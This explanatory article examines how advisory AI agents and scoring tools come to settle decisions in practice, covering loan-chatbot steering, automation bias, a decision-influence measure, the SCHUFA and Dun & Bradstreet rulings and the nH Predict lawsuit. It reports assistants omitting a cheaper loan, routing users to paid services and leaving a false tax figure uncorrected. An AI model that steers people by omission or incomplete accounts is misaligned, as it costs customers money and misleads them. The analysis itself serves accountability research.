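# When an advisory AI agent becomes a de facto decision maker

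## How advice can settle a decision that someone else is meant to make

Banks, insurers and public agencies use AI agents to answer questions, estimate what a person needs and suggest a next step. An agent here is software, now usually based on a large language model, that converses with a user or works through a task. Operators often say that these agents only provide information, and that the customer still picks the loan or the caseworker still grants or refuses the benefit. An agent is advisory if its operator describes it as informing or recommending while a person or institution makes the decision. As with older tools such as credit scores and care estimates, an advisory agent's output can settle the matter before the person who formally decides has weighed anything.

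Suppose a bank customer wants to borrow $6,000 to replace a boiler and asks the bank's chat assistant what a personal loan would cost over three years. The assistant replies that she would pay about $205 a month at 14% interest, adds that a fixed payment makes budgeting simple, and links to the application form. A disclaimer under the chat window says that the assistant provides information and does not give advice. Everything in the reply is true, but the bank also sells a home improvement loan at 9%, with the same term, fees and conditions, and she qualifies for it. That loan would cost her about $191 a month, or a little over $500 less in total. Because she does not know the cheaper loan exists and the assistant does not mention it, she applies for the one at 14%.

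She formally made the decision, but the 14% loan is a dominated option, meaning one that leaves the chooser worse off than another option would in every circumstance. Few people would take it if they saw both loans. A de facto decision is an outcome that follows an agent's output in nearly all cases, although someone else formally decides. One customer's loan is not enough to meet this definition, but if nearly every customer who asks this question ends up with the 14% loan, the assistant is in effect choosing their loans.

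Steering means shifting people towards one outcome, whether or not anyone intended it. The bank's assistant may have done this only because the home improvement loan was missing from the documents it draws on.

### Framing, routing and omission

The boiler exchange contains three ways of steering. One is framing, which means presenting the same facts in a way that makes one option look better. "About $205 a month" and "about $1,380 in interest" describe the same loan, but the first makes it sound less burdensome. The effect is old and well known in medicine. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) recounts that patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate. Similarly, an insurance assistant can describe a policy with a $2,000 deductible as saving $30 a month or as leaving the customer to pay the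 first $2,000 of any loss.

Routing is sending a person to one product, form, queue or office rather than another. Someone who tells a benefits agency's assistant that back pain has stopped her working might receive a link to the unemployment form or to the disability form. If the office that handles the first form cannot award the second benefit, the choice of link largely determines which benefit she can get. The consumer organisation Which? found a milder case when it tested chatbots in Britain in 2025. When its researchers asked how to check a tax code and claim a refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity both linked to companies that charge for the work, next to the free government service. This pushed users towards the paid services, but they could still choose the free one.

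Omission is leaving out an option, cost, right or deadline that would matter to the choice. The 9% loan is one example. Another would be explaining how to reapply for a refused benefit without mentioning that the claimant has 30 days to appeal. Omission is the hardest of the three to notice because it leaves the reader no statement to check. Which? also asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", the amount a British saver may put into tax-free accounts each year. The allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave investment advice without correcting the figure, and a saver who acted on it could have broken the tax authority's rules.

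### The customer who chooses and the employee who decides

An agent can influence a customer or claimant who is making her own choice, like the borrower with the boiler. It can also influence an employee who is making a decision about her, such as a loan officer reading a credit assessment or a caseworker reading a suggested award. The borrower sees the reply that steers her, but when the output goes to an employee, the person it concerns may never see it.

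*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan from an AI system's credit assessment. The usual safeguard in such a case is that a human makes the final decision. The paper explains that the employee may only "rubber stamp" the assessment because they have too little time, context or skill to judge the individual case, or because following the computer can reduce their share of the blame. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that the machine may supply the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation together, which leaves the human little to do except quickly endorse the result.

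Workplace rules can have the same effect. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which draws on workers' accounts of the AI systems in their jobs, distinguishes assistants from managers by whether employees had to justify departing from the system's output. A system counted as an assistant if professionals were expected to evaluate and override it, and as a manager if they normally followed it and needed a reason not to, even if it only produced recommendations. One worker in a decision-support job described the AI recommendation as the starting point for the professional's own decision. Other workers had to explain to customers decisions that the system had effectively made. Another described the remaining human supervision as a weekly visit to check that staff were following the system.

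That last arrangement is one possible end point of scope creep, in which an agent's role grows from informing decisions to shaping or making them, without a matching change in its declared purpose or safeguards. Responsibility then becomes hard to assign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and applies a different test to each. A prediction has to be accurate and fair. A recommendation needs proper grounds, so it must not, for instance, rest on an attribute that the lender is not allowed to use. The test for a decision is whether the person who adopted the recommendation used judgement or acted by reflex, and whether she could in fact have overridden it. Execution also raises questions of authority and of whether anyone can undo the act. On this view, when an employee adopts a recommendation without judgement,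 whoever is responsible for the recommendation is also responsible for the decision.

A simple figure to collect is the override rate, the share of an agent's recommendations that the human decision maker does not follow. A rate near zero is a warning that the agent may in effect be making the decisions, but it is not proof, because a careful caseworker will also agree with a good agent most of the time.

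### Nudges and the pension default

Research on steering people's choices long predates chatbots. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives. People must also be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. *What Is a Nudge?* explains that putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge but banning junk food does not.

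The best-known evidence comes from American pensions. Until April 1998, employees of a large health care and insurance company who wanted to join its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan, had to fill in a form or telephone, then pick a contribution rate and a fund. From that month the company enrolled all new employees at 3% of pay, in a low-risk money market fund, unless they declined. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired after it, when both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. (Frey and Ethayarajh, like many others, give the rise as 49% to 86%, but 49% was the earlier group's participation a year later.) The gap between groups of employees also shrank, with participation among the lowest paid rising from 13% to 80%.

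The default also kept some people from saving more. Of the participants hired under the new rule, 76% contributed exactly 3%, against roughly 10% of participants hired earlier. Most of them were new savers who would otherwise have contributed nothing. But Madrian and Shea calculated that about 12% of the new employees contributed 3% when they would have saved at some other rate without the default. Inertia was part of the explanation. The other part, which matters more for advisory agents, was that many employees took the default as investment advice from the company.

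Automatic enrolment has since become ordinary, and US law now requires it in most new plans. Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026), covering the plans the investment company administers, reports participation of 94% where enrolment is automatic and 64% where employees must sign up. The effect on what people eventually save is much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Employees without it catch up over time, and many people cash out their accounts when they change jobs. Where plans raised contributions each year by default, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase. A test that ends when the customer clicks could therefore overstate an advisory agent's effect on her finances.

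Framing by an agent fits the definition of a nudge fairly well, and so does placing a link first in a list, but omitting an option fits badly. The 9% loan stays on the bank's price list, so formally nobody has removed an option, but the borrower can't easily avoid the omission's influence because she doesn't know about the loan. An employee at the company Madrian and Shea studied could at least see that she was in the plan.

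### Automation bias

A second line of research began in the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied how pilots and others used automated aids. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits them with introducing the idea of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it almost the same way and report that it persists with newer AI tools.

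Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a series of studies for NASA, describes an experiment that measured how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft: they kept a marker on a moving target, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave instructions that the instruments contradicted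 on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

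A claims handler can make the same two errors. If her system marks a sound claim as suspicious and she refuses it without looking further, she commits a commission error. If the system omits a clause that would have covered the loss and she misses it too, she commits an omission error. A heavy workload probably makes both errors more likely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found that complacency, a closely related failure to monitor an automated system, appears when several tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not prevent it.

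In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid did better across all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. The aid caused some errors but prevented more. Someone who ignored it altogether would have avoided automation bias but shown underreliance, the rejection of automated advice that is correct.

### Measuring decision influence

Agreement between a person and an agent does not show that the agent made the difference. The person might have chosen the same thing anyway. To find out, an investigator has to change what the agent favours and see whether choices change with it. Decision influence is the share of people choosing an option when the agent favours it, minus the share choosing it when the agent favours another:

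decision influence = (share choosing A when the agent favours A) − (share choosing A when the agent favours B)

Suppose that 200 similar applicants must each choose between loan A and loan B, and that each is randomly assigned to one of two versions of the agent. In the first group of 100, the agent favours A, and 80 people choose A. In the second group of 100, it favours B, and 30 people choose A. The agent's influence is the difference, 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points. With only two loans, counting the people who choose B gives the same result (70% − 20%).

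If nobody reacts against the agent by doing the opposite, the figures mean that 30 people in every 100 take A regardless of the agent's advice, 20 take B regardless, and the other 50 take whichever option the agent favours.

At 0, the agent's preference has no effect, and the same share of applicants choose A under either version. At 100, everyone chooses A when the agent favours A and nobody does when it favours B, so the agent's output settles every case even though the applicants still sign the forms. The figure can be negative if people distrust the agent enough to choose against it.

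The override rate cannot replace this test. If 95% of applicants already want A and an agent always recommends A, the override rate is 5%. The agent then appears to be making the decision, though it may have no influence. Random assignment matters because a working agent may favour A for people whom A suits. If those people choose A, the gap between the groups mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of their circumstances.

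Whether an agent's high influence helps or harms people depends on what it favours. Suppose option A is $500 cheaper than option B for everyone. When the agent favours A, 20 people in every 100 overpay by choosing B. When it favours B, 70 do, and the group's total loss is $25,000 higher. The agent's influence is 50 percentage points in both cases.

How good the advice must be depends on how well people would choose without it. Suppose 60 in 100 would find the cheaper loan, A, by themselves. If the agent favours A for a randomly chosen share *q* of applicants and B for the rest, 30 + 50*q* in every 100 end up with A. This is more than 60 only when *q* is above 0.6. An agent that favours A 90% of the time raises the number to 75, but one that favours it half the time lowers the number to 55, leaving customers worse off than they would be without the agent.

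So a low score can also be a bad sign, because it may mean that applicants are ignoring sound advice. *The social consequences of AI delegation* raises concerns about rubber-stamping but grants that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise accepts that decisions tend to improve when an AI system recommends and a human makes the final call. But it objects to having the human judge after seeing the output, because the human must then tell accurate advice from inaccurate. The borrower with the boiler had no basis for making that distinction.

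### What people ask chatbots about money

There is now some evidence on how often people put themselves in this position. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini. Half of the American users had at least one conversation about financial services in the three months covered. About a third of those conversations concerned banking and credit, 14% benefits and public aid, and 7.5% insurance. Bilal and colleagues sorted the conversations by how much authority the user gave the AI system.

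| Level | What the user wants from the AI system | Example prompt | US share | India share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Facts or explanations | "What is the early repayment charge on my mortgage?" | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | Analysis or advice that bears on a choice | "Should I refinance?" | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | Carrying out a transaction or a standing task | "Find the best savings account and move my money" | 0.3% | 0.1% |

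The shares add up to more than 100% because one conversation can carry several labels, so at least 22% of the American conversations involved both "inform" and "shape". People ask what a savings account pays and, a line or two later, how it compares with the others. Even when an operator promises "information only", many users ask for more than that within one chat.

The shape level covers more than choosing a product, though. In the American data, its largest part was problem-solving, such as what to do about a double charge, at 27.8% of conversations. Comparing products or strategies made up 16.9%, and asking for the best one made up 14.4%.

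The data have limits. The participants volunteered and were paid. The American ones were younger than the population (58% were aged 18 to 34, against 29% of adults) and more likely to be women and to have household incomes under $50,000. A trained classifier assigned the labels, and it scored about 71 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. The Act label was especially hard to learn because real examples were so scarce that most of the training examples were synthetic. The conversations took place on general chatbots from August to October 2025, so they show little about a bank's own assistant, or about what people delegate now that agents can do more.

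Bilal and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider how much AI shapes decisions as well as whether it carries them out. An auditor could also apply their labels to an agent's answers, but the labels record what the user asked for, not how the answer affected the choice. The borrower with the boiler asked only what a loan would cost, so her question would be labelled "inform".

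## The SCHUFA credit score, an informational number ruled to be a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely consumers are to pay their debts. It grants no loans, and it argued that it only helps prepare decisions made by its business customers. On 7 December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected that argument. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision about a person if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned a statistical score, but the same question arises whenever one party supplies an output and another formally makes the decision.

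### The refused loan

A lender refused a loan to the applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined how it calculates scores. It would not disclose which facts it used or how much weight each one carried, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business customers, and that they made the decisions about contracts.

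A SCHUFA score estimates how likely a person is to behave in a certain way in the future, such as repaying a loan. The company places her in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. If a score of 85.96% is read as the chance of repayment, about 14 in every 100 people in such a group fail to repay, so a score that looks high can still be poor.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed that decision to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, so the defendant is the state, not SCHUFA. In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court paused the case and asked the CJEU how to read EU law. In this procedure the CJEU interprets the law and takes the facts from the national court.

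The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a bank loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment does not describe how OQ's own application was handled. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision, but no such employee appears in the judgment.

### Article 22, condition by condition

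The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

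The CJEU reads the article's "right" not to face such decisions as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes the right. An organisation may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Other articles of the GDPR entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which OQ wanted from SCHUFA.

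The Court found all three conditions met. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble states that a decision "may include a measure" with significant effects, and the Court considered this broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The second condition was met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden described it as automated. On the third condition, the Court relied on the finding that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, and concluded that the score at the very least affects the applicant significantly.

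The Court's important step was to treat the score itself as the decision. Nobody at SCHUFA reviews each score, so having an employee at the bank review the file no longer takes the case outside Article 22. If the Court had treated the bank's refusal as the decision, the bank could have pointed to that employee to argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. Noguera reports that before the ruling, companies had thought a human step at the end was enough to avoid the rule.

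The Court's second argument was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ might not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and owed her no explanation. The bank would owe her one but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that businesses would get around Article 22 by dividing the work in this way.

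None of this made credit scoring illegal. It meant that SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions whenever lenders drew strongly on its scores.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The judgment sets no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on the score. The Court refers to a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, a score that plays a "determining role", and refusals in "almost all cases". These phrases could describe different degrees of reliance. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants with low scores presumably fits all three descriptions, but a bank that refuses 70% might fit only the first.

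The finding also covers only low scores. A bank might reject everyone below a cut-off and examine the other applications with care. The score would then determine the outcome for the people it rejects but be only one of several factors for everyone else, and the judgment offers little help in deciding whether those higher scores are decisions too. It is also unclear how the test applies to a score that raises the interest rate on a loan but doesn't prevent it. The Wiesbaden court thought that scores normally determine "whether and how" a lender contracts with someone, but the finding the CJEU relied on was about refusals.

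A high refusal rate, like a low override rate, does not measure influence. Suppose a bank refuses 190 of 200 applicants with low scores, or 95%. If it would have refused 180 of them even with good scores, because their incomes were too low, the scores' influence on refusals is 5 percentage points. If it would have refused only 20 of them, the influence is 85 points. "Draws strongly" seems to describe only the second case, though the refusal rate is the same in both.

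Who has to prove reliance is just as uncertain. The CJEU did not have to weigh evidence of reliance, because it was already part of the question the court received. In another case someone would have to prove it, and the applicant would struggle to, because she sees only her own refusal while the lender holds the records of all the others. The GDPR requires a controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use personal data, to be able to demonstrate that it follows the law's basic principles. One could argue that the scoring company must therefore show that its customers do not rely heavily on its scores, but the judgment does not go that far.

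### The objection that a score is only an opinion

In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, data protection lawyers Boardman and Lölfing question the Court's starting premise. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors other than the score. A lender that complies makes the decision itself, with the score as an input. Boardman and Lölfing expect the judgment to cause a lot of uncertainty.

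The contracts are weak evidence against the Wiesbaden finding, though, because the finding was about lenders' actual practice and a clause shows only what a lender has promised. The disclaimer under a bank's chat window has the same weakness. A lender's records would be better evidence, for example if they showed that it often approves people with low scores after looking at their income and savings.

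Genicot welcomes the judgment but sees a problem with it, because whether a score is a decision now depends on what the buyer does with it. The same score of 85.96% could be a decision if it goes to a bank with a fixed cut-off, but only information if it goes to a bank that weighs it against other evidence. SCHUFA may have to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't yet know how each customer will use the result. Landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores.

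Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets consumers obtain their scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are later used for. This would give people in OQ's position an explanation without a dispute about the lender's reliance on the score. But Article 22 prohibits decisions as well as giving rise to rights to information, so his proposal would also forbid scores that hardly affect anyone, unless an exception applied. A duty to explain all scores, separate from the prohibition, would avoid this.

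### Germany after the judgment

The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden without deciding whether an exception applied. According to the Wiesbaden court, the only candidate was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which, among other conditions, requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores calculated exclusively from address data. But the section regulates the use of a score, not its creation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU wrote that if the section was incompatible, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of Article 22.

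The German government tried to close the gap by legislation. In February 2024, the cabinet approved a bill to replace section 31 with a new section 37a, which covered the creation of scores as well as their use and banned basing them on addresses or social network data. The governing coalition collapsed that November, and the bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term.

Boardman and Lölfing also question why the contract exception played no part. A lender could argue that it needs a score to decide whether to sign a loan agreement. They note that consent would be a poor substitute, because it is not freely given if refusing means losing the chance of a loan.

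### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the duty to explain

If a score is a decision, the person is entitled to an explanation, but the SCHUFA judgment did not settle what explanation is sufficient. The CJEU addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the company, like SCHUFA, invoked trade secrecy.

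The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A customer could learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one.

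A company cannot refuse the request just because it involves a trade secret. If it wants to withhold something, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law cannot decide the outcome in advance by excluding access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The ruling makes the SCHUFA test more useful to applicants. If a company could have met the duty to disclose "logic" with a page of coefficients, OQ would have had little to contest. An explanation of which facts mattered lets a person check them, and OQ believed the data she wanted erased were wrong. But the ruling helps only people whose scores count as decisions, which still depends on the uncertain meaning of "draws strongly".

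### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a statistical model to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sort people into high, medium and low groups. The middle group would have had the best access to expensive support such as training. Counsellors could change the classification, and the AMS described the system as an aid to them.

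The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, largely because counsellors, not the model, would make the final decisions. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned the Federal Administrative Court's ruling. It reasoned that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined how counsellors classified people, and sent the case back for findings on how much counsellors would rely on the calculation.

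The Austrian court applied the SCHUFA reasoning to a public agency, the AMS, which would have both calculated the score and used it. In the original dispute, SCHUFA calculated the score and a separate company used it, so OQ risked finding that neither could or would explain the result. Despite this difference, the court treated reliance on the score as the central question, which suggests that the test can also apply when an organisation's staff follow its own system.

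It also shows that the question is hard to answer before a system is in full use. An agency can present its guidelines and training material and promise that counsellors will think for themselves, but only their decisions will show whether they do.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU has not changed Article 22, but a change is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, criticised the proposal for moving away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi focused on the contract exception, warning in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that companies could more easily justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract.

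The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first removed the amendment and then returned to the issue. By June 2026, a draft of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contained a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) on the contract exception. According to the recital, a company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would answer a common objection that automated lending can't be "necessary" when banks employed loan officers for so long.

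The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. None of it is law yet, because the European Parliament must first adopt its own position and the two sides must then agree on a text (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The Parliament's position is due in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

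The June recital concerns when an automated decision is allowed, not what counts as one. If it became law, the "draws strongly" test would still determine whether a score falls under Article 22, but lenders could more easily defend the scores that do. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to an explanation, which would become more important as the prohibition weakened.

### A chatbot whose recommendation the lender follows

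The rulings so far concern numerical scores, so applying them to a chatbot requires inference. Boardman and Lölfing report that Hamburg's data protection authority considers the SCHUFA judgment relevant to AI-based decision systems generally. They call such broad readings an overstatement, since an AI system's output may be only one factor in the final decision, but they accept that the judgment could cover other providers of critical decision support. Noguera expects it to affect insurance, health, housing and employment.

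Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an assistant built on a large language model. It reads each application, writes a half-page summary and ends with "approve" or "decline". Officers follow 97% of its recommendations to decline. The first condition of Article 22 looks easy to meet, because "decline" is closer to a decision than a probability is. The second is probably met too, since the assistant evaluates the applicant's finances without human involvement. For the third, the 97% rate resembles the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA judgment, and the bank's logs would contain the evidence that OQ could not have gathered herself.

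The bank could reasonably reply that its officers agree with the assistant because it is right, and that they would have refused the same people anyway. To test this, the bank could have some officers judge applications before seeing the recommendation and compare their refusals with those of officers who see it first. The bank could also reply that there is no gap in protection, because a bank that runs its own assistant can't send the applicant to another company for an explanation. Boardman and Lölfing suggest that courts might distinguish cases without that risk, though the Austrian jobseeker case points the other way.

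A summary without a recommendation is harder to classify. If the assistant reports two missed payments but omits the hospital stay that explains them, the officer may refuse the loan even though the assistant never recommended refusal. The bank's logs would contain no recommendation to compare with the outcome, so only an experiment with different summaries could show that the omission changed the decision.

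The result would also be difficult to explain. SCHUFA could have listed the facts and weights in its formula, but it was unwilling to. A language model can produce a fluent list of reasons, but they may not be what led to its recommendation, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied. The bank could instead change one fact at a time, such as income or length of employment, and run the application again. It would need to repeat each run, because the same model can give different answers to the same file.

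Probably none of this would help the borrower with the boiler. The SCHUFA test concerns a third party that relies on an output to decide whether to contract with someone. She relied on the assistant's reply herself, and the bank approved the loan she asked for.

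## nH Predict, a care estimate at the centre of a US health insurance lawsuit

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court could take lenders' reliance on the score as given, but in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit in federal court in Minnesota, the two sides dispute whether the insurer relied on a computer estimate called nH Predict. Patients, and the estates of patients who have died, say UnitedHealth let the estimate decide when to stop paying for their care. The company says that only its doctors refuse coverage and that they do not rely on the estimate. The case began in November 2023, and no court has yet ruled on which account is true.

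The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. They wanted their plans to pay for post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a serious illness or injury, usually following a hospital stay.

### From hospital discharge to the end of coverage

naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an account critical of the insurer, puts its database at about six million patients.

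In a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, UnitedHealth Group (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool". According to the filing, it estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how intensive her therapy will be, how much her physical functioning may improve, how much help she will need after leaving and whether she is likely to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went next. The data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, and the company says it does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

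On this account, care coordinators handle most of the work. They are nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals who can approve coverage, but only a medical director, who is a physician, can refuse it. When a hospital patient needs a place in a nursing facility, a coordinator reviews the request. Coordinators have not used nH Predict for these reviews since May 2023, and UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on it to refuse care at this stage.

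The estimate matters more once the patient is in the facility. A coordinator uses it to plan the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home, and to help set the dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or passes the case to a medical director. If the director decides against the patient, she receives a notice that coverage is ending, and she must leave, pay for the stay herself or appeal. naviHealth employs about 1,500 coordinators for these continuing stays and about 122 medical directors in all.

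At each review, staff are supposed to judge whether the patient still qualifies for Medicare coverage. Among other conditions, the patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, in practice, be able to get it only in a skilled nursing facility. nH Predict's estimate is based on how long similar patients stayed, which is at best indirect evidence of whether this patient meets those conditions. Some of those similar patients may have left because their own coverage ended.

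### What each side says happened

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, lived in Wisconsin and was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that Lokken's medical records show the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies the plaintiffs' account of how it decided to refuse coverage.

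According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and made employees follow its "rigid criteria" under threat of dismissal. They say the company knew the tool was inaccurate because appeals reverse over 90% of its claim denials and over 80% of its prior authorization denials. They also allege that patients who won an appeal would promptly receive another denial, and that the company paid the few claims that reached the late stages of appeal, so that nobody obtained a final ruling.

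UnitedHealth denies all of this. According to the 2025 ruling, the company denied using nH Predict at all, but its memorandum a year later describes how coordinators use it. The earlier denial presumably referred to coverage decisions. By the company's own account, the estimate goes to the staff who decide when to review a patient and whether to send her case to a doctor, but it plays no part in the doctor's decision to refuse coverage.

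### What reversals on appeal can show

The "90% error rate" that many posts and articles about the case attribute to nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims and 0.2% of the patients appeal. If 90% of those 200 appeals succeed, the insurer was wrong in 180 cases. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 refusals. From the appeals alone, the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked refusals were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

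The true rate is probably below 90%, because people with strong cases, or with a doctor willing to write on their behalf, have more reason to appeal. But a low appeal rate is not evidence that the remaining refusals were right, because these patients are old and recently out of hospital, and some will give up on claims they would have won.

A reversal on appeal does not always mean that the refusal was wrong, because the appeal may include records that the first reviewer lacked. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth paid late-stage claims to avoid a final ruling. If it did, those reversals would reflect its legal tactics rather than a judgement about the refusal.

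It is also unclear whose refusals the figures describe. UnitedHealth Group says that part of the allegation appears to concern market-wide data, and it denies that the figure for advance approvals is true of its own refusals. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The requests covered many kinds of treatment, most of them unrelated to nursing facilities. High reversal rates are therefore common in this market with or without nH Predict.

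Independent clinicians would have to examine a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed, to estimate the error rate. A high error rate would not prove that the estimate had determined the decisions, because doctors working without any software can also refuse too many claims. The alleged reversal rate is still a good reason to draw such a sample, since it suggests that reviewers usually disagreed with the refusals they examined.

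The Senate's evidence concerns denials, not appeals. In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle post-acute care. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

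This fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff, training and review procedures as well as the tool, and any of these could have raised the rate. Post-acute claims also include stays in the hospitals where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. UnitedHealth points out that the Senate report discusses other software, including a model that approves some requests automatically and a proposed tool for flagging refusals that patients were likely to appeal.

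### How an estimate could bind staff

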